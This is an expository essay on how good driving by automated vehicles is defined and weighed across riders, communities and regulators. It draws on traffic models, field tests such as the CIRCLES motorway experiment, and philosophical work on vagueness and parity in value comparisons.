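# What counts as good driving for automated vehicles, and who decides when riders, communities and regulators disagree

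## The criteria of good driving and the three levels at which they are judged

An automated vehicle (AV) has a computer system that performs the whole driving task, at least under stated conditions such as good weather or a mapped part of a city. Human drivers learn a standard of good driving from lessons, traffic law and other drivers, and apply it case by case, often without being able to state it. An AV needs that standard in its software, either as a formula engineers write or as a score the system learns from examples. Every vehicle running the software applies the same standard.

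Somebody therefore has to define and balance the competing interests. Tolksdorf, Tejada and colleagues (2026) observe in *Considering Perspectives for Automated Driving Ethics* that this job now falls mainly on the AV's designer. The designer's choice affects riders, cyclists, residents and road authorities, who want different things from it.

### Five criteria and a measure for each

Researchers have proposed many qualities of a good driver, including predictability, courtesy, assertiveness, self-confidence and fuel economy, but *Being good (at driving)* (Fraade-Blanar, Favarò and colleagues, 2025) found no agreement on which matter most. Most of these qualities fit under five criteria: safety, lawfulness, efficiency, comfort and fairness.

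Safety is freedom from crashes and from the risk of injury. Its simplest measure is the crash rate, such as crashes per million kilometres. Serious crashes are rare, so engineers also count near misses and track quantities such as time-to-collision, the number of seconds before two road users would hit each other if neither changed course or speed.

Lawfulness is compliance with the rules of the road, the traffic laws on how to drive, which legislators wrote in natural language for human drivers. One measure is violations per thousand kilometres. *From Operational Design Domain to Action* (Shinde, Hajieghrary and Hurtado, 2026) groups courtesy and predictability with law, but describes the legal part as largely testable and the social part as harder to specify. Keeping the two separate is clearer, since a driver can obey every traffic law and still confuse or annoy people nearby.

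Efficiency means reaching the destination without wasting time, energy or road space. The usual measure is delay, the travel time beyond what the trip would take on a clear road. Comfort is how the driving feels. Engineers commonly measure it by jerk, the rate at which acceleration changes, which passengers feel as a lurch when it is high.

Fairness concerns who bears the burdens of driving. Of these, engineers have tried hardest to quantify risk, so the measure here is how risk is divided between a vehicle's occupants and everyone else. An AV changes that division whenever it moves sideways in its lane, because giving a cyclist on one side more room leaves less for a truck on the other. *An Ethical Trajectory Planning Algorithm for Autonomous Vehicles* (2022) presented a planner meant to distribute risk fairly among road users. Tolksdorf and colleagues object that this planner estimated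 risk only from the AV's perspective. A driver who has the AV in a blind spot knows less about its movements than the AV knows about the driver's, and a cyclist suffers far more in a collision than the AV's passengers do.

To see whether the difference matters, they simulated 683 traffic scenes with a planner that could minimise the AV's own risk, the risk to others, or the average of the two. Compared with minimising only the AV's own risk, minimising the average raised the AV's risk score by 7.5 to 8.7 per cent and cut the score of each other road user by 8.4 to 22.3 per cent. Minimising only the risk to others produced the highest total risk, because it shifted so much risk onto the AV. These results come from a model in which the other road users did not react to the AV, and the researchers set by hand how uncertain each one was about its movements. Even a perfect estimate of how risk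 is split would not settle which split is fair.

The other measures also have gaps. Fraade-Blanar and colleagues note that if insurers set premiums by how often drivers brake hard, drivers have a reason to avoid hard braking, even though it is a common way to avoid a collision. A low count of hard braking could mean smooth, attentive driving or a reluctance to brake when needed.

Shinde and colleagues, who work for the automated-driving developer Torc Robotics, treat safety, compliance, comfort and efficiency as constraints that apply at the same time and conflict with one another, and they decline to rank them. They do not include fairness. They call efficiency the most underspecified of the four in academic work, which may be partly because the word covers so much.

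### Individual, community and regulatory levels

At the individual level, people judge driving by its effect on one person, such as the rider or a cyclist the vehicle is passing. At the community level, the test is the combined effect on a street, a neighbourhood, a city or a stream of traffic. At the regulatory level, the test is a set of rules that a state, national or international authority can enforce. Some of those rules compare the AV with a "careful and competent" human driver.

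Efficiency means something different at each level. For a rider, it is trip time. For a traffic engineer responsible for a street, it is throughput, the number of vehicles or people that get through in an hour. A public authority judges it by the burden that taxpayers and bystanders share, including lost working hours, emissions and the road space that vehicles occupy. A robotaxi that stops in the traffic lane outside its rider's door can therefore be efficient for the rider, who is saved a walk, but inefficient for the street, because it blocks a lane.

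The other criteria stretch in similar ways.

| Criterion | Individual level | Community level | Regulatory level |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety | One person's chance of injury on a trip | Injuries per year on a street or in a city | Evidence that the risk stays within an accepted limit |
| Lawfulness | Exposure to a fine or to blame | Whether people can rely on others to keep the rules | Violations that an authority can penalise |
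| Efficiency | Trip time | Throughput of the street | Public cost |
| Fairness | Risk one person bears for another's benefit | How risk and delay fall across groups and districts | Equal protection that the law requires |
| Comfort | Jerk in the seat, or unease beside a passing car | Whether people feel able to walk or cycle there | Limits on harsh manoeuvres |

The three levels are points of view, and one person may hold all of them. Fraade-Blanar and colleagues point out that the same road user may be a passenger, a pedestrian and a cyclist within a week, and they cite two road-safety researchers' remark that people accept risks as a society but experience them as individuals. Experts also reason from both individual and collective points of view. Suryana, Calvert and colleagues (2025), in *Reasons and Principles for Automated Vehicle Decisions in Ethically Ambiguous Everyday Scenarios*,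 interviewed 18 AV experts, 12 from universities and 6 from industry. The experts often appealed to personal motives, such as arriving on time, when they predicted what would happen in a traffic scene, but leaned more on collective values, such as shared road safety and lower emissions, when they said what ought to happen. Their concerns about fairness also varied in scope. Some discussed how an AV treats vulnerable road users, such as pedestrians and cyclists, who lack a vehicle's protection. Another worried that AV-only lanes would shut out people who cannot afford an AV.

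### Drivership: good driving as meeting expectations

Drivership, proposed by Fraade-Blanar and colleagues, tries to unify the criteria by asking what road users may expect of each other. It applies to human and automated drivers alike and grew out of roadmanship, an earlier idea that covered only safe driving. Its vocabulary comes partly from the philosopher Cristina Bicchieri, who distinguishes empirical from normative expectations. In driving, empirical expectations are beliefs about how other road users will behave, and normative expectations are beliefs about how they ought to behave. Drivership adds furtherance expectations, which are beliefs about what drivers could do to improve the road system.

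Waymo's *Introducing Drivership*, a short public summary, illustrates the scheme with drink-driving. People expect, from experience, that some drivers on the road are drunk. They also think drivers ought to be sober, and because sobriety would save lives, this normative expectation is also a furtherance expectation. After a minor motorway collision, the three expectations differ. Experience suggests that one party may drive off. The norm is for both to pull onto the shoulder. Some researchers and police forces would prefer both to leave at the next exit, where a second crash is less likely.

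Good driving, on this account, is what a driver ought to do and plausibly can do. For example, the average car needs 132 feet to stop from 60 mph and the record is 86, so nobody can reasonably demand a stop in 75. Within the limits of what is feasible, Drivership covers two kinds of behaviour. Safety-centric behaviour directly affects the chance of injury. Socially aware behaviour carries no clear or immediate risk of injury and has more to do with custom and courtesy, such as whether a lane change feels like cutting in. Safety comes first, in that an unsafe manoeuvre cannot count as Drivership however courteous it is, but a discourteous one can if it is safe.

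This vocabulary is useful, especially for separating what traffic does from what people think it should do. For example, an AV that copied common practice would speed. The vocabulary is much less useful for settling disputes, because it relies on norms that most people already share and follow. The paper's example of a missing norm is hands-free phone use at the wheel, on which opinion is divided. The paper also sets aside where normative expectations come from, and the sources it suggests for finding them range from regulations to casual conversation. The question of who decides whether a norm is settled remains open.

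Four of the seven primary authors, including the first two, work for Waymo, which develops AVs and runs a driverless taxi service. The other three are at universities. Under their scheme, a risk can count as reasonable if the driver behaved properly, even if a severe collision follows. There is a good argument for this, because otherwise an AV stopped at a red light would be a bad driver whenever someone ran into it. But a developer also benefits from a standard that judges conduct separately from outcomes, and benefits more if the developer helps define proper conduct.

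### How an automated vehicle picks a manoeuvre

An AV can apply a standard of good driving only through a calculation that it repeats many times during a drive. It detects the objects around it, predicts where they will go, generates candidate paths and scores them. The formula or learned score it uses to rank the paths is its objective function, which engineers call a cost when the system minimises it and a reward when the system maximises it. *A Framework for Ethical Decision-Making in Automated Vehicles through Human Reasons-based Supervision* (Suryana, Rahmani and colleagues, 2025) uses a planner in which the cost of a path is the sum of four terms: length, lack of smoothness, closeness to obstacles and intrusion into areas that traffic rules forbid. The planner assembles paths from short ready-made movements and searches for the one with the lowest cost. A controller then turns the chosen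 path into steering and acceleration. Some requirements work as hard limits, so a path that breaks one is rejected however low its cost. For the other requirements, the outcome depends on how much weight each term has.

### The cyclist and the solid line

A constructed example makes the conflicts concrete. A cyclist rides at 15 km/h along a street with a 50 km/h speed limit. For the next 600 m a solid centre line forbids drivers to cross into the oncoming lane. An AV carrying a rider comes up behind the cyclist, with five cars behind it, and nobody in the AV can take the wheel. It has three options:

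- (A) follow the cyclist for the whole 600 m;
- (B) cross the line while nothing is coming the other way, and leave the cyclist 1.5 m of room;
- (C) stay in the lane and pass with 0.8 m of room.

The 600 m take 144 seconds at 15 km/h and about 43 seconds at 50 km/h, so option A delays the AV by about 101 seconds. If all six vehicles stay in line, the total delay is about 605 vehicle-seconds, where one vehicle-second is one vehicle delayed by one second, however many people are in it. Passing under B or C saves only the AV's own 101 seconds, because the five drivers behind must still get round the cyclist.

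The example is close to a real case, in which Tesla's Full Self-Driving Beta stayed behind a cyclist on a no-passing road while a human driver overtook illegally. *Assessing the Alignment of Automated Vehicle Decisions with Human Reasons* (Suryana, Rahmani and colleagues, 2025) starts from this case and models three parties: a driver who wants to save time, a cyclist who wants room and dislikes having a car close behind for long, and a policymaker who wants vehicles to keep to their lane. In the model, a narrow pass serves mainly the driver, a wide pass suits both driver and cyclist, and following satisfies only the policymaker. The paper assumes these preferences and writes them as equations, though it draws on studies of how drivers and cyclists behave.

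In the constructed case, a rider in a hurry favours B or C. The people in the five cars behind want the AV out of the way and have little reason to care how it passes, as long as there is no crash in front of them.

The cyclist is the person most at risk from C. *A Geometry-Informed Computer Vision Method for Detecting and Examining Overtaking Vehicles* (2026) reports that overtaking accounts for a disproportionate share of severe and fatal injuries among cyclists, and that field studies in several countries find many passes closer than the recommended distance. B gives the cyclist room and ends the encounter quickly. A removes the danger of the pass but leaves the cyclist with a car behind for more than two minutes.

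Residents may disagree. Those who drive through the street benefit from anything that keeps traffic moving, while those who cycle, or whose children do, have reason to prefer A or B. An authority that enforces the centre line favours A. Where the law sets a minimum passing distance of a metre or more, C also breaks a rule, so the authority could not accept it as the lawful way to pass.

The experts whom Suryana and colleagues interviewed watched a video of nearly the same scene, with a double yellow line, an empty opposite lane and a passenger due at a meeting. Several thought the AV should overtake, because staying behind the cyclist would disrupt traffic and frustrate passengers, and the cyclist might find a car close behind stressful. Only one said it should stay behind, and that expert was the only one who specialised in the law of AVs. The interviewers had asked what would happen, so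 the experts volunteered these opinions, and the counts don't show how the whole group was divided. Several experts also predicted that a human driver would take over and pass, which the constructed example rules out.

Drivership does not determine which option is best here either. People expect drivers to respect a solid line, give cyclists room and avoid holding up traffic unnecessarily, and no option meets all three expectations. The law can also affect the choice. One of the experts said that drivers in the United Kingdom may overtake a cyclist travelling below 10 mph. The cyclist in the example is travelling at 15 km/h, or about 9.3 mph, so a similar exception could make B lawful until the cyclist sped up by just over 1 km/h. The example assumes that no such exception applies.

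## Traffic models and road experiments: when good driving for one is bad for many

In the case of the cyclist and the solid line, people wanted different things. But conflict between the individual and community levels can arise even among law-abiding drivers who all want to get to work and wish each other well.

### Following distance

The number of vehicles a motorway lane can carry in an hour depends on how closely they follow one another. Suppose every vehicle is L metres long, travels at v metres per second and stays h seconds behind the rear bumper of the vehicle ahead. One vehicle then passes any fixed point every h + L/v seconds, so the lane carries 3600/(h + L/v) vehicles an hour. For 5 m cars at 30 m/s (108 km/h), a gap of 2 seconds gives about 1,660 vehicles an hour and a gap of 1 second about 3,090.

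If 2,000 cars an hour arrive at the lane, it has spare capacity with the 1-second gap. With the 2-second gap, a queue of about 340 cars builds up in the first hour, and a driver who joins the end of it waits about 12 minutes. A single AV that keeps a gap of 2 seconds instead of 1 delays its own rider by one second, which nobody would notice, but it also delays every car queuing behind it by one second. With 340 cars behind it, their combined delay is nearly six minutes.

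The rider still has good reasons to want the longer gap. One is braking. Hayat, Alanqary and colleagues (2023), in *Traffic smoothing using explicit local controllers*, give a formula for the highest speed at which a car can avoid hitting the car in front, however hard that car brakes:

safe speed = √(2b × (d − s + u²/2B))

Here d is the distance to the car in front, s is a reserve distance, u is the front car's speed, and b and B are the hardest braking that the following car and the front car can manage. Suppose s is zero, the front car can brake at 8 m/s² and the follower at 6 m/s². From 30 m/s the front car stops in about 56 m and the follower in 75 m, so the follower needs a gap of 19 m even if it reacts instantly. A 1-second gap is 30 m, and the remaining 11 m allow less than 0.4 seconds for reacting. A computer might react that fast, but few human drivers could. A 2-second gap leaves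 about 1.4 seconds. Worn tyres or a wet road can use up the margin. If the follower can brake at only 5 m/s², the safe speed with a 30 m gap drops to 29.4 m/s, so at 30 m/s it would hit the car in front even if it reacted instantly.

The longer gap is also more comfortable for riders. *Prediction Horizon Requirements for Automated Driving* (Muñoz Sánchez, van der Ploeg and colleagues, 2024) adapts earlier research on passengers and classes braking up to 0.89 m/s² as comfortable and anything above 1.89 m/s² as highly uncomfortable. If the car in front slows from 30 to 20 m/s at 2 m/s², a follower that starts braking at the same moment but stays within the comfortable range gets about 31 m closer before their speeds match. That is about half of a 60 m gap but more than a whole 30 m gap, so a car following at 30 m would have to brake harder than is comfortable.

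Carmakers sell to the person in the car, and Lee, Wang and colleagues (2024) observe in *Traffic Control via Connected and Automated Vehicles* that commercial driver-assistance systems concentrate on safety and driver comfort, not on the efficiency of the transport system. The lane formula exaggerates the loss of road capacity because it assumes a perfectly steady stream. Real traffic at 1-second gaps has little room to absorb a change of speed, and can break down well before it reaches 3,090 vehicles an hour.

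### Route choice

In 1968 the German mathematician Dietrich Braess showed that a new road can make every driver's trip longer. In a standard version of his paradox, 4,000 drivers make the same trip by one of two routes. The northern route begins with a narrow road that takes T/100 minutes, where T is the number of cars on it, and continues on a wide road that always takes 45 minutes. The southern route has the same two kinds of road in the opposite order. The drivers divide equally, 2,000 to each route, and everyone takes 20 + 45 = 65 minutes.

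The city then opens a link from the end of the northern narrow road to the start of the southern narrow road, so short that crossing it takes no time. Even with all 4,000 cars on it, a narrow road takes 40 minutes, less than the 45 minutes on either of the other roads. Every driver therefore takes both narrow roads and the link, and everyone spends 40 + 40 = 80 minutes. No driver can save time by switching alone, because either old route would take 85 minutes.

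If all the drivers ignored the link, their trips would take 65 minutes again, but each driver would then be tempted to use it to cut the trip to about 40 minutes. The lowest possible average is about 64.7 minutes, which requires sending 500 drivers over the link and dividing the rest between the old routes. The 500 arrive in 45 minutes and the other 3,500 in 67.5, so most drivers are worse off than before the link opened.

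An AV operator could shorten other drivers' trips, but its own customers would gain nothing. Suppose it runs 1,000 of the 4,000 cars and sends half along each old route, while the other 3,000 drivers keep using the link. Each narrow road then carries 3,500 cars and takes 35 minutes. Drivers using the link arrive in 70 minutes, ten minutes sooner than before, while the AV riders still take 80. Any of those riders could see on a phone that the link would take 70 minutes.

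Navigation apps already give each user the fastest route, and some of those routes run through residential streets. *Negative Externalities of GPS-Enabled Routing Applications* (Thai, Laurent-Brouty and Bayen, 2016) modelled the Los Angeles road network with a growing share of drivers using such apps. In the model, average travel times fell, but traffic rose in the cities beside the motorways as drivers left congested stretches for local roads. In January 2018 Leonia, a New Jersey borough near the George Washington Bridge, closed about 60 of its streets to non-residents at commuting times because of this kind of traffic. The closure is evidence that the borough objected strongly, but it doesn't establish how many of the cars were there because of an app.

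Travel time doesn't measure most of what residents object to. If 200 drivers an hour each save two minutes by using a side street, they save 400 minutes in total, but a car passes the homes there every 18 seconds on average. A planner that minimises total travel time will send the cars down that street unless its objective function also penalises noise and danger.

### The crossing game

In *Pedestrians, Autonomous Vehicles, and Cities* (2018), the urban planning researcher Adam Millard-Ball modelled street crossings without signals as a game of chicken, in which two drivers head straight for each other and the one who swerves loses. The pedestrian and the driver both want to go first but would rather wait than collide, so each one's best move depends on what they expect the other to do. Human drivers nearly always stop for someone in the road, but pedestrians wait on the kerb because a driver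 might be drunk or looking at a phone. They would not have that doubt about an AV they knew would always yield.

Even a very small chance of being hit can be enough to deter a pedestrian from stepping out. Suppose, using invented numbers, that stepping out saves 10 seconds and that the pedestrian would wait 1,000 hours to avoid one collision. Stepping out is then worthwhile only if the chance of a collision is below 1 in 360,000. A pedestrian might well hesitate to trust an unknown human driver that much, but would trust a machine with a reputation for always stopping. Millard-Ball concluded that pedestrians would be able to cross with impunity. He thought this could make city neighbourhoods better for walking, but that it would also slow AVs down and discourage people from adopting them.

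Always yielding to pedestrians slows AVs more at busier crossings. Suppose an AV needs 5 clear seconds to get through, and pedestrians arrive at random and step straight out. If q is the average number of pedestrians arriving per second, the average wait is (e^(5q) − 5q − 1)/q seconds. The wait is 1.5 seconds with one pedestrian every 10 seconds on average, 17 seconds with one every 2 seconds, and 142 seconds with one every second. An AV that always yields would work well in a suburb but would hardly move outside a railway station at rush hour.

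In *When Should the Chicken Cross the Road?*, Fox, Camara and colleagues (2018) modelled the two parties as approaching each other in turns. Each chose to move slowly or quickly and signalled its intentions only by its position. The best strategy for both included a small probability of allowing a collision. A vehicle that never takes that risk gives way every time its opponent presses on. No regulator would approve a vehicle that occasionally allows a collision deliberately, and the researchers suggested looking for other signals to replace the threat of one.

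There has been little evidence since then. In *Ghost Driver* (2016), which predates both models, Rothenbücher and colleagues hid a driver inside a car-seat costume, and most pedestrians treated the apparently empty car much like any other. But those pedestrians were meeting such a car for the first time, and the prediction concerns people who have learned what it will do. At the end of 2024, *Washington Post* columnist Geoffrey Fowler reported that Waymo's cars often failed to stop for him at a marked crossing in San Francisco, which casts doubt on the premise that AVs always yield. However, people have also blocked robotaxis on purpose, which suggests that some do count on the car to stop. Neither observation tests the prediction properly, which would require counting how often people step out on the same streets before and after AVs become common there.

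Simulations used to design AVs often leave out this strategic side. Muñoz Sánchez and colleagues simulated 6,600 encounters between one AV and one crossing pedestrian, varying how many seconds ahead the AV could foresee the pedestrian's movements. Foresight of 1.6 seconds was enough to prevent collisions, 7 to 8 seconds gave the best travel times, and comfort kept improving up to 15 seconds. So the best design depended on the criterion, even when only one vehicle's performance counted. But the AV received perfect forecasts of the pedestrian's path, which assumes that the AV's actions don't affect that path.

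### One controlled car on a ring road

Engineers have also tried to make a vehicle drive for the benefit of the traffic around it, specifically to reduce stop-and-go waves. In dense traffic, one driver brakes slightly, the next reacts late and brakes harder, and eventually a car further back stops. The stoppage then travels backwards along the road, even though there is no crash or lane closure.

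Stern, Cui and colleagues (2017), in *Dissipation of stop-and-go waves via control of autonomous vehicles*, put 21 or 22 cars on a single-lane circular track 260 m around. They told the drivers to follow the car ahead and close any gap that opened up. One car could control its own speed while a person steered, so it was not fully autonomous. In each of three experiments, a stop-and-go wave formed within three minutes without any outside cause. The speed-controlled car then began to hold a steady speed close to the traffic's average, slowing only when the gap ahead became too short. That gap grew when the car in front sped away and shrank when it braked, so the speed-controlled car rarely had to brake and the drivers behind had a smaller wave to pass on.

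| Experiment | How the car kept its speed | Fuel use (litres per 100 km) | Hard braking (events per vehicle-km) | Throughput (vehicles per hour) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Automatically, at a speed set from outside | 24.6 to 14.1 | 8.58 to 0.12 | 1,827 to 2,085 |
| B | A trained human driver | 21.8 to 17.0 | 9.50 to 2.27 | 1,828 to 2,008 |
| C | Automatically, at a speed it estimated itself | 29.0 to 20.9 | 9.66 to 2.47 | 1,755 to 1,711 |

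These figures are averages over all the cars, and they compare the period with the wave to the best period under control, which favors the method. In experiment A the result depended heavily on the speed. At 6.5 m/s throughput was 1,780 vehicles an hour, lower than with the uncontrolled wave, and at 8 m/s the wave returned. The best setting was 7.5 m/s, but a second spell at that speed gave 1,938 vehicles an hour, compared with 2,085 in the first. The highest throughput of the run, 2,133, came after the researchers switched the controller off. The savings in fuel and braking look solid, but the evidence for a gain in throughput looks weak.

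The improvement had little downside for anyone on the ring. No car could overtake, so the special car didn't lose its place by leaving a gap. On a road with several lanes, other drivers can move into the gap, and Stern and colleagues designed their controllers to close large gaps partly for that reason. Experiment B also shows that a human driver can produce the benefit without automation, though drivers who want to get home have little reason to.

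### A hundred cars on a motorway

The CIRCLES project, a consortium of universities that worked with carmakers, tested the idea on a real road. According to Vanderbilt University's *CIRCLES*, the project aimed to reduce fuel consumption for all vehicles in the traffic stream by controlling a few, which conventional cruise control does not attempt. *Validation and Calibration of Energy Models with Real Vehicle Data* (2025) gives the general goal as improving the energy efficiency of motorway traffic by at least 10 per cent.

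In November 2022 the consortium put 100 cars, 97 of them Nissan Rogues, into morning rush-hour traffic on Interstate 24 near Nashville, on a stretch where 276 cameras could follow every vehicle. According to Lee and colleagues, a central server combined reports from the cars with commercial traffic data that was about three minutes old, and calculated a target speed for each place on the road. A modified cruise control in each car used that target while keeping a safe distance, and a human driver steered.

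The cars made up an estimated 1 to 3 per cent of the traffic, and nobody expected them to remove every wave. Their controllers were engaged 38 per cent of the time on 16 November and 78 per cent on 17 November, and people drove the cars as usual the rest of the time. Lee and colleagues attributed the rise to better data links and to drivers becoming more comfortable with the system.

The paper's results section maps estimated fuel use across time and road position and describes suggestive episodes, but it does not give an overall fuel saving. On 16 November, for example, two cars under automatic control damped a traffic wave. The wave grew again when it reached four cars with their controllers off, then shrank when it reached several with their controllers on. A stretch of especially wasteful traffic that morning coincided with a cluster of inactive controllers. But drivers may switch a controller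 off because the traffic is already bad, so the coincidence doesn't show which caused which.

The fuel figures are also estimates. The engineers calculated each vehicle's consumption from its speed, its acceleration and the slope of the road. One term grows with the square of acceleration, so in the calculation a car that keeps speeding up and slowing down burns more fuel than one that covers the same distance steadily. On flat roads the simplified formulas came within 4 per cent of a detailed vehicle simulator's results. The project's energy results rely heavily on the accuracy of these models, according to *Validation and Calibration of Energy Models with Real Vehicle Data*, which reports a later check against real vehicles on rollers.

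The clearest result comes from Hayat and colleagues, who followed one Toyota RAV4 through one wave on 16 November and compared the traffic ahead of it with the traffic behind. Speed variance, a measure of how much speeds differ between cars and over time, was 52 per cent lower in the 400 m behind the car than in the 1,400 m ahead. The effect weakened beyond about 600 m, and over the full 1,400 m behind the car, variance was 5 per cent higher than in front. This is good evidence that one car can calm the traffic near it, but it covers only one car and one wave. The car also had human help, because the driver was supposed to follow the computer's commands by hand when the controller disengaged in very slow traffic, while a researcher watched from the passenger seat.

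Temple University's *Experiment on smart interstate may pave the way to better fuel efficiency* (2022), published in the month of the test, said that a single equipped car could influence up to 20 surrounding cars and that every vehicle on the road would benefit. The person in the equipped car bears the inconvenience of holding back while traffic ahead pulls away, and another driver may take the space. A close cut-in could switch the controller off. Hayat and colleagues report speed variance but not how long their car took compared with cars in other lanes, so any delay to its occupants is unknown.

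In this case taxpayers covered most of the cost. *Design, Preparation, and Execution of the 100-AV Field Test* lists the US Department of Energy and the National Science Foundation as sponsors, and the consortium hired more than 150 people to drive. Car owners might not do the same without pay, especially if they dislike leaving a large gap to the car ahead.

### What the models assume away

Before the Nashville test, Lee and colleagues simulated their candidate controllers and scored each on fuel economy, throughput and average speed across all simulated vehicles. No score measured the controlled car's rider separately, so a controller could have done well by slowing that rider down. Muñoz Sánchez and colleagues measured how one AV performed but left out the traffic behind it. Measuring how much a rider gives up to benefit other traffic would require a simulation that reports both sets of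 results from the same run.

The simulator that the CIRCLES team built to train and test controllers also has only one lane, so it omits the most obvious drawback of leaving a gap, which is that other drivers can cut in. The team did find that the priorities in the score had to change with the traffic. In a stop-and-go wave they wanted the best fuel economy without loss of throughput, and at a bottleneck they put throughput first. Lee and colleagues add that their system could pursue any other objective the operator gave it.

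The lane calculation and Braess's paradox both hold the number of trips fixed. In practice, a faster road attracts people who would otherwise have stayed at home, taken the train or left at another hour, so extra traffic would use up part of the gain from shorter gaps. The extra cars would also need room on the exit ramps. The CIRCLES team faced this problem on a small scale and split its fleet between two routes because 100 cars on a single loop would probably have backed up an exit ramp.

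Adding up delays also requires a decision about what to count. Suppose an AV with one rider saves 15 seconds by pulling out in front of a bus carrying 40 passengers, and delays the bus by 10 seconds. The manoeuvre saves 5 vehicle-seconds but loses 385 person-seconds, or 395 if the bus driver is counted too. A traffic model can calculate any of these totals, but somebody has to choose which one goes into the objective function.

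## Philosophical arguments: whether the criteria have a correct ranking

Someone choosing between vehicle-seconds and person-seconds may be looking for a right answer or inventing one. People who disagree about good driving may lack facts, mean different things by the same words, or hold values that no single scale can rank. More data would help if they lack facts, but not if their values conflict. Philosophers have long studied how these kinds of disagreement differ, often using the example of how many grains of sand make a heap.

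### Three accounts of "driving too cautiously"

"Driving too cautiously" is vague in the same way as "heap" in the sorites paradox, the standard example of vagueness. Taking one grain from a heap of sand leaves a heap, but taking enough grains one at a time leaves no heap, although no single grain seems to have made the difference. Similarly, an AV may have to turn across oncoming traffic in which cars arrive at random, one every 5 seconds on average. By the same formula as for an AV that yields to pedestrians, its average wait is 3.6 seconds if it accepts a gap of 5 seconds, 22 seconds if it insists on 10, and 80 seconds if it insists on 15. Most people would call the AV too cautious with a 15-second gap and few would with a 5-second gap, but it is hard to believe that some particular tenth of a second in between makes the difference.

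In *Hard Choices in Artificial Intelligence*, Dobbe, Gilbert and Mintz (2021) argue that disputes about the safety of AI systems are vague in this way. They match each of three philosophical accounts of vagueness to a remedy that some AI researchers already favour.

Epistemicism is the view that a sharp boundary exists even if nobody knows where it is. If so, there is an exact gap in traffic, perhaps 7.3 seconds, and the AV is too cautious if it waits for a longer one at that junction. A rider and a resident who disagree about the gap lack information. Preference learning tries to supply it by estimating an objective function from people's choices, ratings or observed driving. Engineers could record which gaps human drivers accept and ask passengers to rate each wait. Dobbe and colleagues object that the relevant behaviour may be hard to observe, or that observing it may require surveillance.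 The estimate also depends on whom the engineers observe, because drivers may accept more risk than a pedestrian crossing the side road would agree to.

Ontic incomparabilism holds that there is no boundary to find, even for someone who knew everything. Dobbe and colleagues connect it with value pluralism, the view that human values are too varied for any one scheme to rank. A parent outside a school and a passenger late for a hospital appointment could agree on every risk and still have no common standard for how long the car should wait. The remedy on this view is refusal, so the parent's neighbourhood could reject AVs that turn across the school crossing, or all AVs. Refusal protects people whose values the designer left out, but Dobbe and colleagues call it an open question whether refusal alone can lead to anything fairer.

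Semantic indeterminism is the view that the problem lies in language, because a concept is only as definite as a community's agreement on how to use it. A taxi driver may call a car too cautious when it is slower than other traffic, and a safety engineer may call it too cautious when its delay does not reduce risk. Both use the phrase correctly by the standards of the people they talk to. Dobbe and colleagues pair this view with the equitable outcomes approach, in which developers adopt a measurable definition of fairness and check results across groups. For the turning AV, developers might check whether it leaves slow walkers as much time as fast ones. The pairing is loose, because a view about the meaning of words does not imply that groups should fare equally. Dobbe and colleagues say that this approach postpones the dispute, and someone still has to choose the definition of fairness.

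Each account can be right about part of the same disagreement. The rider and the resident could first look at the same crash data, then each give a number of seconds instead of saying "too cautious". If their numbers still differ, they probably value different things or put different people's interests first.

### Parity and the small-improvement argument

People may still be able to compare their options when values conflict. The philosopher Ruth Chang (2013), in *Incommensurability (and Incomparability)*, distinguishes values that lack a common unit from options that cannot be compared at all. A rider can be certain that a child's safety matters more than arriving on time without knowing how many minutes of delay it is worth. If some values have no common unit, Chang argues, cost-benefit analysis cannot measure them accurately. Neither could an objective function that adds delay to danger.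 She notes that Aristotle denied that money measures all value but hinted that an agreed currency might be good enough for practical purposes. This argument may be the best defence of the weights in an AV's planner.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Incommensurable Values* describes a harder comparison from the philosopher Joseph Raz, in which someone must choose between good careers as a lawyer and as a clarinettist. Neither career seems better. According to the small-improvement argument, they aren't exactly equal either, because then a slightly better legal career would beat the musical one, and it doesn't seem to.

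The argument applies to the cyclist on the street with the solid line. Suppose a city official judges, after careful thought, that neither following for 600 m nor crossing the line with 1.5 m of room is better overall. An engineer then improves the AV's following slightly, so that its rider feels fewer jolts and nobody loses any time. If following and crossing had been exactly equal, the smoother following would now be better than crossing. If the official still cannot say that it is, the original options were not equal, even though the official judged neither to be better.

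Chang (2002), in *The possibility of parity*, argues that such options can stand in a fourth relation, "on a par", in which they are comparable but neither is better and they are not equal. She argues for their comparability through a chain of small steps. In the cyclist case, the chain begins with a pass at 0.3 m, which is clearly worse than following and therefore comparable with it. Widening the pass by 10 cm seems too small a change to make comparable options incomparable. After twelve such steps the pass is at 1.5 m and should still be comparable with following. Elson (2014), in *Heaps and Chains*, objects that this argument has the same flaw as the heap of sand, because "comparable with" is vague. Chang had foreseen the objection and denied that the phrase is vague, but Elson finds her defence unsuccessful.

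Other philosophers reject parity. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy lists some who think that one option is better or the two are equal, but we can't tell which. Others, including John Broome, think it is indeterminate whether one option is better than, worse than or equal to the other. Critics have found many counterexamples to a principle that Broome's main argument relies on, and the debate remains open.

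If an AV designer does not know which option is better, research might settle the question, but it will not produce a winner if the options are on a par or their ranking is indeterminate. The encyclopedia also describes Wlodek Rabinowicz's definition of parity, under which two options are on a par when it is reasonable to prefer either one. If following and crossing are on a par in this sense, a cyclist and a commuter can rank them in opposite orders without either being mistaken.

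Chang argues in *Parity, interval value, and choice* that no representation of value by intervals is compatible with parity, and gives a mathematical proof. If this is right, an engineer cannot build parity into software by giving each manoeuvre a range of scores and treating overlapping ranges as parity.

### From one chooser to many

Chang developed her account of hard choices, in which options are on a par, for a single person or authority. An earlier version of the Dobbe paper, *Hard Choices in Artificial Intelligence* (2020), quotes her view that when reasons don't settle the choice, the person can commit to some feature of one option, and the commitment becomes a reason to choose it. For example, someone who commits to living as a musician then has a reason to choose the clarinet.

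The people using a street have no single will that could make such a commitment. If a developer commits its AVs to following cyclists, it also commits the five drivers behind. Dobbe and colleagues therefore treat hard choices as political once they involve many stakeholders, whose interests and power differ. Their conclusion is sound, but it depends less on parity than they suggest. A rider who wants to get home and a cyclist who wants room may each have a definite ranking, in which case they have an ordinary conflict of interests. Parity adds that neither can accuse the other of miscalculating.

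Dobbe and colleagues propose handling these conflicts through dissent. They draw on the philosopher Elizabeth Anderson, who argued that dissent restrains a majority and also keeps decisions experimental, because it lets those in charge learn that a law or policy isn't working. In AI development, Dobbe and colleagues use the word to mean deliberate feedback that falls outside what the system has received before and challenges the agreement behind its design.

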